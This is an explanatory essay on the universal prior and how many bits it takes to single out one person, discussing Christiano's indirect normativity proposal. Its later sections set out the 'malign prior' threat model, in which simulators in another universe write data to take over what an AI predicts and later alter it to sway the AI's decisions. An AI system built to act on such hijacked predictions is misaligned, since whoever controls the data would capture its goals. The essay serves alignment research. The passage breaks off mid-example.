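# How many bits it takes to single out one human under a universal prior

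## What does it mean to define a person by the simplest program that fits their data?

The universal prior assigns probabilities to hypotheses before any evidence comes in. Each hypothesis is a computer program that outputs data, and shorter programs get more weight. Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, proposed the idea in the 1960s, so many writers call it the Solomonoff prior. It serves mostly as an ideal model of learning from experience, but some proposals in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, have used it to specify a person. These proposals define an AI's goal as whatever a particular human would say after long reflection. They define that human as whatever is described by the simplest program that fits the person's recorded data.

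This definition may pick out the wrong program. A program that simulates the physics of our universe must also specify where the person is and how to turn what is there into data, which takes many bits. A shorter program might simulate a universe whose inhabitants deliberately write out the same data in a place that is easy to specify. Those inhabitants would then control what "the human" says next. The dispute over this possibility is largely about how many bits each program needs, so it helps to know how much difference one bit makes.

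### The universal prior

Take a universal machine, which is a computer that can imitate any other computer once it has a suitable program. Fill its input with random bits by tossing a fair coin, and let it run. The prior probability of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here |p| is the length of program p in bits, and the weight 2^(−|p|) is the chance that the first |p| tosses spell out p. No program may be the beginning of a longer program. Each sequence of tosses therefore begins with at most one program, so the weights of all programs add up to at most 1.

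The description length is the number of bits in a program that produces the data. A string of a million zeros has a short description because a brief loop can print it, but a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. There are 2^n strings of n bits and fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits, so most strings have no short program.

To learn from an observed string x, we discard every program whose output doesn't begin with x and keep the relative weights of the rest. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1)/M(x), the fraction of the remaining weight that belongs to programs whose output continues with a 1.

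Suppose two programs both reproduce the data, and one is 5,000 bits long and the other 5,010. Their weights are 2^(−5000) and 2^(−5010). Only the ratio of the weights matters, and it is 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. In general, a program that is d bits shorter than another is favored by 2^d to 1, whatever their lengths. If these were the only two programs left, the longer one would have about 0.1% of the probability.

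Under a universal prior, a program 30 bits shorter than its rival is favored by odds of about 1.07 billion to 1. A 400-bit lead gives odds of about 2.6 × 10^120 to 1, yet 400 bits is only 50 bytes, the size of a 50-character line of plain text. A modest saving in length can therefore make one program overwhelmingly more probable than another, and an error of a few dozen bits in estimating a length can change which program is favored.

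Two refinements matter when the programs stand for broad kinds of explanation. First, weights add, so many longer programs can together match a shorter one. For example, 1,024 programs that are each ten bits longer than a rival have the same total weight as the rival. Second, programs can fit the data to different degrees. In one common version of the prior, programs output probabilities for the data instead of the data itself. Each halving of the probability that a program gives the actual data then counts against it as much as one extra bit of length. A program that is 30 bits longer than its rival therefore matches it if it makes the data 2^30 times as probable. If both make the data equally probable, the shorter program has more weight.

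Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything and no general test can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. This is a serious obstacle to making predictions with the prior, but less of a problem for using it in a definition. If we cap the length and running time of the programs, the sum over them becomes a finite calculation with a definite answer, even though it would take far too long to carry out.

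### The choice of machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, but only to a limited extent. Suppose a program for machine V is n bits long. Machine U can run the same program if it first reads an interpreter, a piece of code that makes U behave like V. If the interpreter is c bits long, the description length on U is at most n + c. Since c depends on the two machines and not on the program, changing the machine changes every description length by at most a constant.

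The constant may be large. If an interpreter takes 10,000 bits in each direction, or about 1,250 characters of code, a hypothesis that leads by 400 bits on V could lead by as much as 20,400 bits on U, or trail by as much as 19,600. The theorem guarantees only these limits, though switching between two ordinary programming languages might well lengthen or shorten both hypotheses by similar amounts, which would cancel much of the shift.

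It is also easy to rig a universal machine to favor any chosen string. Suppose a machine prints that string when the program is a single 1, prints nothing when the program starts with 1 to 100 zeros followed by a 1, and treats whatever comes after 101 zeros as a program for an ordinary machine. It is still universal, because it can run any ordinary program with 101 zeros added in front. The chosen string has a prior probability of at least one half, and all ordinary programs together share at most 2^(−101). Alexander Pruss (2026), a philosopher, makes the same point with a language in which only fairies have short descriptions. Anyone who took priors from that language would start out nearly certain that fairies exist. Pruss thinks that in practice we have little choice but to start from some ordinary human language.

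The constant does not matter for many theorems about the universal prior, because it stays the same while the data grow without limit. But it can matter when choosing between two explanations of one finite record. People who use the prior in informal arguments tend to imagine a machine like an interpreter for a familiar programming language, and the bit counts in this debate depend on that assumption.

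### Why define a person at all?

An AI that maximizes something needs a definition of it, and nobody knows how to write down what people value. In *Indirect decision theory*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano treats this as normal. He thinks his own utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are) probably has no simple specification, and he would define it by the judgments he would reach after idealized reflection.

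The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's topic index, describes it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. People do something similar when they buy a present for a friend whose tastes they don't know. "Whatever she would choose" is still a definite target, and they can look for evidence about it.

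The method also removes one incentive to cheat. *Superintelligence 21*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, compares two systems whose owner sometimes calls an action "friendly". If a system's goal is to hear the word, it has a reason to get the owner to say it as often as possible, even by trickery. A system that instead treats the word as evidence about a hidden standard gains nothing from trickery, because that would only make the evidence less reliable.

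All this presupposes that the AI's goal refers to the right person. A name is enough in conversation, but a goal in exact mathematical form can't rely on names, and the phrase "what she would choose" has to become an expression that a computer could in principle evaluate. One route would be a complete scientific model of her brain, specifying what every cell does and how the cells connect, but that requires more neuroscience than anyone has. With the universal prior, we could instead record enough data about the person and use simplicity to single out the process behind the data, in the same way that a scientist prefers a short law to a long table of measurements.

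### Christiano's 2012 proposal

Christiano (2012) developed this idea into a definition in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, on his blog *Ordinary Ideas*. Bostrom later discussed the scheme in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 21* summarizes the AI's goal as the value function that a specific virtual human would report if he had a large amount of computing power and could make virtual copies of himself.

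The definition starts with a real person and high-resolution data about them. The data could be a long list of pairs, each matching a stimulus (a sight, a sound, a line of text) with what the person or their brain did next. However the measurements are made, they form a finite string of bits.

The virtual human is the simplest system that matches the data. If the data are pairs of inputs and outputs, this system is the shortest program that gives the recorded output for every recorded input. The program also gives outputs for inputs that nobody tried, and by definition those outputs are what the person would do. Taking a weighted average over all matching programs gives nearly the same result as using the shortest one, as long as the shortest is some tens of bits shorter than any matching program that behaves differently.

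The measurements alone cannot define the person, because for any reply the person might give to a new question, some program matches the whole record and then gives that reply. For example, a good model of the person could be patched to stop modelling at a certain moment and print a fixed message. If the record and its continuation contain about a million possible moments, naming one takes 20 bits. A message of 50 characters, at eight bits each, takes another 400. The patched program fits the record as well as the original does but is at least 420 bits longer, so the odds against it are about 2.7 × 10^126 to 1. The preference for simplicity therefore selects the original, as anyone would want.

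The virtual human is then placed in a hypothetical setting with enormous computing resources and asked what is valuable. Before answering, he can make copies of himself to divide the work, use the computers to check ideas, and put off hard philosophical questions until he understands them better. The definition uses the value function he eventually reports.

That report fixes the AI's goal, which is to make the world score as high as possible on the function the virtual human would settle on. The AI does not have to run the imagined process, which may need more computation than the universe can supply. It has to estimate the result, as a mathematician can have good reasons to believe something about a number too large to calculate. An AI about as capable as a person could make some progress by asking or watching real people. It might conclude, for instance, that someone who reflected for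 a very long time would still object to the destruction of humanity, and it could act on that long before it knew the rest of the answer.

Because the question is about a fixed hypothetical, the AI cannot change the answer by pressuring the living person. But a virtual human with unlimited computing power might simulate the AI that is waiting for his answer, and might be influenced by it. He would have to guard against that himself.

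"I don't think it's an adequate solution to the AI control problem," Christiano wrote in the opening lines of his proposal. But he saw merit in its precision, which also makes the proposal easier to criticize. To his knowledge, it was the first exact specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without any caveats.

Some of them attacked the delegation. A post on the forum LessWrong, *extrapolating values without outsourcing*, criticizes Christiano for formalizing how to hand the problem safely to a group of human uploads (people running as software) without addressing the problem itself. It proposes working out how humans make choices, idealizing that procedure by its own standards, and giving the result to an AI as its values. The criticism describes the 2012 scheme fairly, but the delegation was deliberate. It lets people who are short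 of time leave the philosophy to someone who has plenty. Delegating also makes it more important to identify the right person, because if the virtual human alone decides what is good, an error about who he is carries over into everything he decides.

Even if the simplest program were a perfect model of the person, the imagined setting would have two other difficulties. A mind that spends effectively centuries among copies of itself lives in conditions unlike any human life so far, and it could go mad or reach conclusions that the original person would reject. An AI might also be very good at acquiring money and power but poor at reasoning about such an abstract definition.

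The problem with bit counts arises earlier, at the step that defines a person from data. Christiano had already written about what can go wrong with formal definitions in *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011), posted on the same blog on 15 December 2011, four months before he proposed this one.

Under this definition, "the person" means whatever the shortest program that matches their recorded data computes. That program need not contain a model of a brain, treat the person as special, or keep behaving as the person would after the record ends. It could be a simulation of our whole universe plus directions for finding one human in it. It could also be a simulation of another universe where somebody has their own reasons for writing out that human's data, and who could then choose the value function the AI goes on to maximize.

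## How many bits does it take to find one person inside a model of physics?

The intended kind of program, which we call a physics-level hypothesis, simulates our universe and reads the person's data out of the simulation. It contains the laws of physics, the initial conditions, and a read-out rule that specifies where in the simulated world to look and how to turn what is there into output bits. The location cost is the number of bits in the read-out rule for one particular person.

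### Why simulate a whole universe?

A program that simulates only the person might seem shorter than one that simulates the whole universe. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* lists four programs that could predict what somebody types next. One simulates the person and their immediate surroundings. Another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the whole universe from the beginning of time, and both then check what that person types. The last simulates a different universe in which somebody has a reason to simulate ours, and it outputs what the person types in that inner simulation.

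The universal prior ignores running time, so simulating billions of years of history adds nothing to a program's length. Specifying the starting state does add length. The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, whose arrangement reflects more than four billion years of accidents, and a program that begins with today's Earth has to specify that arrangement. The early universe was hot and nearly uniform, so a program that begins there may need only a short description. But it then has to find the person, who is already at the center of a local simulation. Xu thinks that simulating the universe and picking out the typing could still be the shortest of the programs set in our own world, although picking it out is likely to be very complicated.

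In *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter roughly estimates how long a program for the laws of physics would be. He allows ten pages of code, or about 20,000 bytes, for the standard model of particle physics together with gravity, including some 20 measured constants. He guesses that the shortest program might be a tenth as long, which gives a range of 16,000 to 160,000 bits. Hutter calls these figures a quick rule of thumb, and they leave out the bits needed to specify the results of random events.

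A direct description of a brain looks far longer. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with roughly 100 trillion connections between them. A list with one bit per connection would be 10^14 bits long, more than 600 million times the length of Hutter's longer program. Brains grow by common rules, so a clever description could be much shorter than this list, but it would still have to include whatever the person has learned. A simulated universe produces both the growth and the learning without further instructions, at least if its physics is deterministic.

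Christiano (2011), in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, applies the same reasoning to his own thoughts. He believes the shortest way to describe them is to give the laws of the universe and then point to his brain. A commenter replied that one could instead compress an explicit description of the brain, and that the result might amount to a small, simple world quite unlike the real one. The commenter doubted that all of general relativity and quantum mechanics is implicit in the mental state of Socrates.

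The objection is strongest when there is little data. A program can always quote a record outright, using about one bit for each bit of data. Quoting a record of 10,000 bits, or 1,250 characters of text, therefore takes fewer bits than deriving it from even the shorter of Hutter's two programs. A high-resolution recording of a person could run to billions of bits, so a program that starts from physics could save many more bits there. Nobody has shown that such a program is shorter than every compromise between quoting the data and simulating physics, such as a program that models only human psychology.

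### Why the location has to count

A program that counts in binary and prints the numbers one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) is a few bytes long. Its output contains every finite string, including the complete record of anyone's life. But to explain a million-bit record with this program, we would also have to specify where in the output the record begins, which generally takes about a million bits.

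Hutter uses this example to argue that a theory of the whole world is incomplete until it includes the position of the observer. He would compare theories by their total length:

Length(initial conditions) + Length(laws) + Length(observer's location)

The counting program takes almost no bits to specify its laws but an enormous number to specify the person's location. Our physics takes more bits for its laws but, Hutter argues, very few for the location, so its total is smaller.

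The cryptographers Wei Dai and Hal Finney had discussed the same idea on a mailing list ten years earlier. Finney (1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, credits Dai with suggesting that we count the information needed both to create a mind and to locate it. Finney applies this to a vat of water. In the time a neuron takes to fire, billions of molecules collide in every neuron-sized region of the vat. If we ignored nearly all of those collisions, we could pick out a pattern identical to the firing of Finney's own neurons. But the program that picked it out would need to be about as large as a full simulation of his brain, so the water would contribute almost nothing to the explanation.

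This grew into a theory called UDASSA. *UD + ASSA* (Finney 2005) describes it as the "Universal Distribution", another name for the universal prior, plus the "absolute self selection assumption". The theory treats your present moment of experience as a random draw from all such moments, each weighted by the universal prior. *Summary of UDASSA*, Finney's longer account, conjectures that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and another that selects the observer. According to *UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, Christiano seems to have reinvented the theory in 2011 before learning of Dai's version.

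Dai had given up UDASSA by then. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, he imagines having to guess which universe he is in, with his answer deciding whether his survivors receive money. UDASSA gives a probability of 0.91 to one universe because so many copies of him live there, but the opposite guess would support his survivors in nine times as many universes. Dai would choose that guess, since the number of copies has no effect on the outcome he cares about. This objection applies to UDASSA as a guide to decisions. It doesn't apply to a proposal that uses the universal prior as part of a definition, because there the lengths of the read-out rules determine the answer whether or not anyone should care about them.

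### An address in coordinates

The bits are easiest to count when the read-out rule is an address, with three numbers for a place and one for a time. The observable universe, the region from which light has had time to reach us, is a sphere about 8.8 × 10^26 meters across. Its volume is about 3.6 × 10^80 cubic meters, or 3.6 × 10^83 cubes 10 cm on a side, each a little smaller than a human brain. Choosing one cube takes log₂(3.6 × 10^83), or about 278 bits. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, which is 4.35 × 10^17 seconds, so choosing one second takes another 59 bits.

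The total is 337 bits, or 42 bytes. A finer grid costs surprisingly little more:

| Size of cell | Length of time step | Bits for place | Bits for time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 1 second | 278 | 59 | 337 |
| 1 micrometer | 1 millisecond | 328 | 69 | 397 |
| Planck length (1.6 × 10^−35 m) | Planck time (5.4 × 10^−44 s) | 615 | 203 | 818 |

Physicists expect current theories to fail at the scale of the Planck length and time, so there is little reason to make the grid any finer. The address grows slowly as cells are added because its length depends on the logarithm of their number. Halving the width of the cells in every direction and halving the time step adds four bits. The universe probably extends well beyond the part we can observe, and making the simulated region ten times as wide adds about ten bits.

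A few details shift the total slightly. The code must make clear where each number ends, which takes perhaps a dozen bits. The coordinates also need an origin, and since the universe has no center, it would depend on how the program lays out its simulation. *UDASSA* points out the odd consequence that a person whose address is k bits shorter than a neighbor's gets 2^k times the weight, and that a person's own weight can change as they move about.

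The 337 bits needed to locate one person are between 0.2% and about 2% of Hutter's figures for the physics. Hutter regards the information needed to locate an observer as tiny, and it is for his purpose of comparing theories of the universe. But a program that matched the physics-level hypothesis in every other respect and needed no address would be about 2.8 × 10^101 times as probable.

### What an address leaves out

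The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometers per second, so a 10 cm cube that contains part of someone's head will contain something else a moment later, unless the coordinates move with the Earth. The read-out rule could give a new address for every sample of data, but at 278 bits each, 1,000 samples would take 278,000 bits, more than Hutter's longer program for all of physics. Giving one address and an instruction for following whatever is there would take far fewer bits. *UDASSA* suggests something similar for following a person's consciousness from one moment to the next. Nobody has written an instruction for following an object this way, and it would have to define what counts as the same object when its atoms are replaced over time.

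The rule must then turn matter into data. A simulation of fundamental physics contains fields and particles, with no labels for objects such as keyboards. To output keystrokes, the program needs a test, stated in terms of what the particles do, that distinguishes a pressed key from an unpressed one. To output neural signals, it needs a test for the brief change in voltage across a cell's membrane, and a way to choose which cells to report and in what order. Hutter puts all of this into a single program that extracts the observations from the universe and contains the observer's location, orientation and powers of perception.

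These instructions could easily be longer than the address. Ordinary code takes eight bits per character, so a routine of 100 characters takes 800 bits, about as much as an address at the Planck scale. Even arbitrary conventions add bits. Specifying one of the 26! ways to assign 26 letters to 26 keys takes 89 bits.

The program could avoid some of this by reading the recording device instead of the person. Hutter uses a video camera as a stand-in for a human observer, partly to avoid the difficulties of modeling one. A computer that stores keystrokes has already applied the keyboard layout and the character code, and its memory is a regular pattern of many nearly identical cells, so a rule that reads those cells might be fairly short. But it would be the wrong rule for defining a person, because after the recording ended it would output whatever the computer stored next.

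Under Christiano's definition, if the program has to respond to new stimuli, a physics-level hypothesis must write to the simulated world as well as read from it, for example by changing the light that reaches the person's eyes. The bits needed to specify this also count toward locating the person, since they depend on where the person is and what their senses are like.

### Searching by description

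The program could also describe a type of object, search the simulated universe for everything that fits, and pick one item from the list, instead of giving coordinates. Hutter does a calculation of this type, in which he sorts all the stars that have ever existed by date of formation. He estimates very roughly 3 × 10^22 stars, so specifying the Sun's place in the list takes 75 bits. Picking the Earth out of eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking one person out of the 7 billion then alive takes 33. The total is 111 bits, a third of the length of the coarse address.

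Picking out one of 8 billion people takes 33 bits, or 37 if we count the roughly 100 billion who have ever lived. Picking out one second of an 80-year life takes another 32. A program that could list all human beings would need only about 70 bits to choose one person at one moment, and it wouldn't have to specify a star or planet first.

The saving depends on how many bits it takes to define a human being, or a star, in terms of particles. Hutter's 111 bits don't include this definition. A star may be fairly easy to define as a large, dense ball of hot gas. "Human" is harder. The definition doesn't have to be biologically correct, but it has to pick out a list that includes the right person and not too much else. It could refer to a chemical feature of living things, or to electrical signals of a certain kind. If choosing from the list takes 70 bits, the search is shorter than the 337-bit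 address only if the definition takes fewer than 267 bits, or about 33 characters of code. A longer definition might still save bits overall if it also did some of the work of following the person and reading their signals.

Mixed rules are also possible. A commenter on Christiano's post proposed pointing to someone as the nearest person to an easily described landmark, such as a supermassive black hole. A program might also look for a person of special importance to later history, if that importance could be described briefly. Under rules like these, some people would take far fewer bits to find than others who are just as real and whose lives are just as complex.

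### Why density matters more than number

Suppose many places in the universe contain a match for the person's data. Each match gives another program that fits, so it seems a universe with more copies should get more weight.

In Bostrom's thought experiment of the presumptuous philosopher, physicists are about to test two equally simple theories, and the second implies that the universe contains a trillion times as many observers as the first. The philosopher tells them not to bother with the experiment, because the universe the second theory describes is a trillion times more likely to contain us.

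Under the universal prior, most of this advantage disappears. A program needs about 40 more bits to pick out one of a trillion copies than to pick out a single copy. A trillion programs, each with a weight 2^40 times smaller, add up to roughly the weight of one program without those bits. Giving the first few copies shorter labels would hardly change the total, since the weights of all possible labels add up to at most 1. *Boltzmann Brains and Within-model vs. Between-models Probability* makes the same point about infinite universes, where even infinitely many copies receive only a limited share of the probability, and the rarer they are, the more bits it takes to locate one.

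For an address in coordinates, the cost therefore depends on density:

cost in bits ≈ log₂(number of possible addresses / number of addresses that work)

If the universe becomes eight times as large and contains eight times as many copies, the address grows by three bits but eight times as many addresses work, so the number of bits needed to find a copy stays the same. If the universe keeps its size and contains eight times as many copies, that number falls by three. The same formula applies to one person who fills several cells. An adult's body occupies about 70 of the 10 cm cubes, so if the rest of the rule can start from any of them, finding the person takes six fewer bits.

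Christiano uses the idea to settle a puzzle about a mind running on a computer whose parts are two atoms thick. Splitting the machine into two computers, each one atom thick, doubles the number of copies of the mind. But two descriptions already pointed to the computation in the thick machine, one for each layer, so the total weight stays the same.

The difficulty of a search depends on the share of the listed items that match. Lifeless galaxies make an address longer, but they don't lengthen a list of living things. A large population of aliens who also fit the description would lengthen that list and make the person harder to find. A narrower definition would exclude them but would take more bits.

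### The quantum branch

All these figures assume that the simulation produces a single history, the one in which the person exists. But quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for many events. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so the program has to locate the right branch as well as the right place. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, calls this a major difficulty for the theory. The number of branches grows exponentially with the number of quantum events, so the part of the program that locates the person "changes from small to enormous". A commenter on Christiano's post compares the task to finding a book in the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of all possible books, where the directions to a book would be as long as the book.

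The problem does not depend on many worlds. If there is a single history and chance decides how it goes, the improbability of the record still adds to the program's effective length. Hutter writes the total as

Length(physics) + Length(read-out rule) + |log₂ P(data)|

where P(data) is the probability that the physics and the read-out rule together give to the actual data. He notes that for theories with quantum randomness the last term is huge.

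Specifying even a small part of human history takes many bits. Suppose that any of 100 million sperm could have fertilized a certain egg and that chance decided which one did. Identifying that sperm takes about 27 bits. A person, their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents come from 15 such events, which take about 400 bits in total. That is already more than the coarse address, and it covers only one kind of chance event over three generations of ancestors.

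The term is smaller than a count of all quantum events would suggest, though. P(data) is a sum over every history that leads to the same data, and most events in distant galaxies make no difference to one person's keystrokes. A search can also accept the person wherever they turn up, so they don't have to appear at one fixed address. Some of the randomness also appears in the record itself. Every program needs about the same number of bits to reproduce pure noise in a recording, so those bits don't favor one hypothesis over another. The physics-level hypothesis is at a disadvantage only to the extent that it needs more random choices than its rivals to produce the same data.

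Finney considers several ways out and finds none of them very attractive. Most branches might contain the same people after all, though he admits this may seem absurd. Or quantum events might only look random, with a short formula generating them from a small starting number, as a computer generates its random numbers. The program would then produce a single history, and specifying the branch would take almost no bits. Even the sperm that produced each of us would have been fixed before the big bang. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose work influenced both Hutter and Finney, also argued that the randomness in physics is only apparent. Hutter agrees that such a formula would make the complete theory much shorter, but nobody has found one.

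Christiano hoped to show instead that the number of ways to specify an observer in a given branch is proportional to the probability that quantum mechanics assigns to that branch under the Born rule. If so, choosing a branch would take as many bits as specifying a random outcome with that probability, and the many-worlds version would need the same number of bits as Hutter's formula. Choosing a branch would still take bits, but the number would be well defined.

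### Which read-out rule is the shortest?

Most of these counts assume that a program has two separate parts, one that creates a world and another that reads from it. This makes the calculation easier, but the shortest program may not be divided this way. The read-out rule could reuse code from the laws of physics. It could even interpret the bit string that encodes those laws as a number and use it as the coordinate of the place to read. Specifying that place would take very few additional bits, for reasons unrelated to who lives there.

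It is also hard to say which features of a person a short rule would use. Height, a position beside a large sign or a date that happens to be a round number could each save bits on some machines and not on others. Rules stated in physical terms fit more naturally into a program that simulates physics, but the shortest of them would probably return data about a single particle or a patch of empty space. A rule that returns one human's keystrokes needs something more specific, and nobody knows how short that addition can be.

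Nobody has written out a complete read-out rule that works. The length of such a rule would be an upper limit on the number of bits needed to locate one person, since a shorter rule might exist. The 337 bits for a coarse address are neither an upper nor a lower limit, because they leave out the motion and the decoding, and a clever search might need fewer bits for the place itself. The total could be several hundred bits if the missing instructions are very compact, but several thousand is just as easy to defend if they resemble ordinary code.

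People looking for a way to write data into their own universe would have an easier version of this problem, because they could choose an output channel with a short description instead of having to describe the place where a particular person happens to be.

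## How could a program that contains simulators be shorter?

Christiano built an argument on this difference in his 2016 post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He imagines that people in 2020 connect a camera to an AI, use the universal prior to predict the camera's next bits from the earlier ones, and base economically important decisions on the predictions. He thinks more weight would probably go to a simulator hypothesis than to a physics-level hypothesis that reads the camera, though most people would expect the physics-level hypothesis to be the best program. In a simulator hypothesis, the inhabitants of a universe, usually not ours, write out the data themselves. Christiano calls these simulators consequentialists, meaning agents with goals.

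He later decided that the post was unclear and that most readers gave up on it. In 2021 he retold the argument as a story about a very old civilization that discovers its entire physics is a small computer program.

### Why a detour can be shorter

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* explains the general idea with an invented programming language called python^10. It works like Python, except that every letter or digit outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. A program that prints "Hello, world!" takes 67 characters, and 50 of them spell the word "print". But Python's "exec" command runs quoted text as a program, and quoted text needs no repetition. Spelling "exec" takes 40 characters, and the programmer can write everything else normally, so this version takes 66 characters.

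Using exec saves only one character here, but it saves nine more for every additional letter. A program with 1,000 letters outside quotation marks would be 8,956 characters shorter with exec, so the shortest version of nearly every long program in python^10 uses it. Even if python^10 had no exec command, the shortest way to write a complicated program would be to start with an interpreter for a better language.

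*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that if python^10 had a security feature that Python lacked, the shortest python^10 programs wouldn't benefit from it, because they would all run as ordinary Python. Similarly, the shortest program that fits a person's data might simulate a universe with inhabitants, and its output would then depend on what they want.

The analogy shows only that an indirect program can be shorter than a direct one. In python^10, exec and its punctuation take 44 characters, and we can count exactly how many characters they save. For a simulated universe, we can only estimate how much length the simulation adds and how much it saves.

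### From simple laws to a written message

A simulator hypothesis begins with a short set of laws. Christiano often describes them as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. At each step, the machine uses the current symbol and its internal state, one of a fixed number, to look up what to do in a table. He expects machines with only two to four states can probably produce universes rich enough for life. This is a guess, and it depends on how many tapes and symbols the machines have.

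The civilization in Christiano's 2021 story lives in a Turing machine with 22 states. With one tape and two symbols, its table would have 44 entries. Each entry takes one bit for the symbol to write, one for the direction to move and about 4.5 for the next state, so the whole table takes about 284 bits. That is less than the 337-bit address of one person in our universe. But the 22 states are fictional, and Christiano doubts that a Turing machine is the simplest description of our own physics.

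The program can produce life without describing it if it runs for long enough, and the universal prior ignores running time. Christiano thinks that if the universe is hospitable, agents with goals will probably appear somewhere and spread until they control most of it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of cells that are either on or off. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbors are on, and an on cell stays on if two or three are. These rules can support any computation, though it is only a conjecture that life would evolve there.

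Eventually the inhabitants work out their own physics. Christiano thinks humans will probably completely understand our universe's laws and initial conditions within the next billion years, and his argument requires only that a reasonable share of civilizations reach that understanding. Those civilizations can then write their universe's laws in many formal languages and see which languages make the laws short.

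In the story, the civilization has also simulated enormous numbers of other civilizations, and it knows that perhaps one in a million defines a universal prior using something equivalent to Turing machines. Its people see nothing especially deep about Turing machines, so they find it striking that their own universe is a very small Turing machine. They take this as a clue that they may exist mainly as a hypothesis someone elsewhere is considering. The clue isn't decisive, because other simple structures could produce exactly the same events.

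The universal prior is a mathematical definition, so every program that outputs a string contributes to that string's probability, whether or not anyone runs the program. What the simulators write therefore affects the correct answer to a question about the prior, and people in another universe may be trying to estimate that answer.

The simulators next consider the simplest way someone could extract bits from their universe. An output channel is any feature of a simulated universe that a read-out rule turns into output. If the universe began with a single cell switched on, that cell's position would be a good candidate for the channel because it takes few bits to specify. Reporting the cell's value directly is also simpler than reporting its opposite.

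Humans could control an output channel too. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from 2100, outputs a 1 if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. Anyone who could move the iron could choose the program's output. The program is too long to have much weight in the prior, so people who wanted influence would look for a channel with a shorter description.

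The simulators need an output channel that starts late, because the first bits of a channel that has run since the beginning of time came from unguided physics and almost certainly match nobody's data. A late start can still have a short description. An arbitrary 1,000-digit number takes about 3,322 bits to specify, but "10 to the power 1,000" takes only a few characters. Alternatively, the read-out rule could start reading once the simulators produce a pattern that would never occur naturally. The physics-level hypothesis also has to specify a start, since the camera sends no data until somebody builds it.

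The simulators then choose what to write. The 2024 post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes Christiano's explanation of how they might do this. They search the universes they care about for places where someone makes important decisions with the universal prior, preferring versions of the prior that give their own universe a lot of weight. They pick one of these places at random, with the odds adjusted for its importance, and work out what data will arrive there, probably by running simulations. In the 2021 story, this research takes a billion billion years of effort, which is still a tiny fraction of the effort available to the civilization.

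The simulators could have picked other places, so only part of their program's weight goes to any one string. People disagree about whether the bits lost this way cancel the bits saved by the short read-out rule.

Finally, the simulators write the data. The civilization in the story carries out extreme high-energy experiments, arranges matter into clumps the size of stars and builds vast numbers of cameras. It uses many channels at once, since many take few resources, and never finds out whether any of them worked. As long as the string agrees with the real data, the program that contains the simulators remains a candidate. Christiano suspects that some simulators would make accurate predictions forever, but that most would eventually change the string to influence a decision.

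A program that behaves well and later changes doesn't have to be longer than one that simply behaves well. The patched model of a person was longer because it had to specify when to stop modelling and what message to print. A program that contains simulators doesn't have to specify either, because the simulators decide both. Extra bits are necessary only if their behavior partly depends on chance. For example, if they would attempt the change in one run out of a thousand, specifying such a run takes about ten bits.

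### Building an object to suit the rule

Most of the reduction in length comes from the read-out rule. The people who design a camera make it convenient for its users, and they neither know nor care how the laws of physics would look as a computer program. A rule that reads the camera must define it in terms of fields and particles, find it and decode its signals. The simulators instead choose a short rule first and then build whatever object it would read. The engineering may be extremely difficult, but it happens inside the simulation and adds nothing to the program's length.

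Christiano illustrates this by supposing that our physics is the Game of Life and that a camera's data are on a hard drive. The drive stores bits as magnetized regions of a disk. Each region would be an intricate pattern of cells, and the drive would be moving across the grid at high speed. The read-out rule would have to define magnetization in terms of cells, follow the drive as it moved and read the regions in the right order. Simulators could instead store the same bits in one cell over time, turning it on for a 1 and off for a 0. The rule would then need only the cell's coordinates, a starting time and an instruction to print the cell's value at each step. If the simulators couldn't switch a cell that fast, they might use one that the rule reads only once every N steps, where N is very large but easy to specify.

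He admits that the example is unrealistic. The Game of Life looks nothing like our physics, and it is an unnatural universe to get from a prior based on Turing machines. He thinks the contrast would be even greater in a realistic case.

Simulators can also choose a favorable location. Suppose their universe began with a small pattern in an endless empty grid. The grid has infinitely many cells, but the weights of the rules that point to them can add up to at most 1, so the weights must shrink toward zero for distant cells. A cell near the original pattern will generally have a shorter description than one far away.

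The physics-level hypothesis could avoid coordinates by describing cameras in general and picking one from a list, but simulators can build cameras too. Suppose 10 billion ordinary cameras match the description, and the simulators add a quadrillion (10^15) that all contain the same data. Picking out one particular ordinary camera then takes about 50 bits, while picking out the simulators' data takes almost none, because nearly every camera on the list contains it.

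This advantage would shrink or disappear if the rule took the earliest match. Christiano acknowledges that an old camera on Earth comes earlier in history than anything the simulators build, and that its world contains fewer interesting structures that could be picked out instead. He thinks both effects are small, but he doesn't estimate them in bits.

He challenged critics to find a plausible rule for outputting a camera's data that he couldn't beat with a simpler rule for outputting data the simulators control. There is some reason to expect him to succeed. In a universe like ours, a sufficiently advanced civilization could build a camera and control its data, or choose a better channel if there is one. This falls short of a proof because nobody has written out both rules in full and compared their lengths, and the simulators' late position in history might matter more than he thinks.

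### An example with invented numbers

In 2021 Christiano illustrated the comparison with two arbitrary figures. He considered a universe with fixed laws and every read-out rule that someone could add to it. He supposed that a fraction 2^(−1000) of these rules read one particular camera on old Earth, and that perhaps 2^(−600) of them read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could influence.

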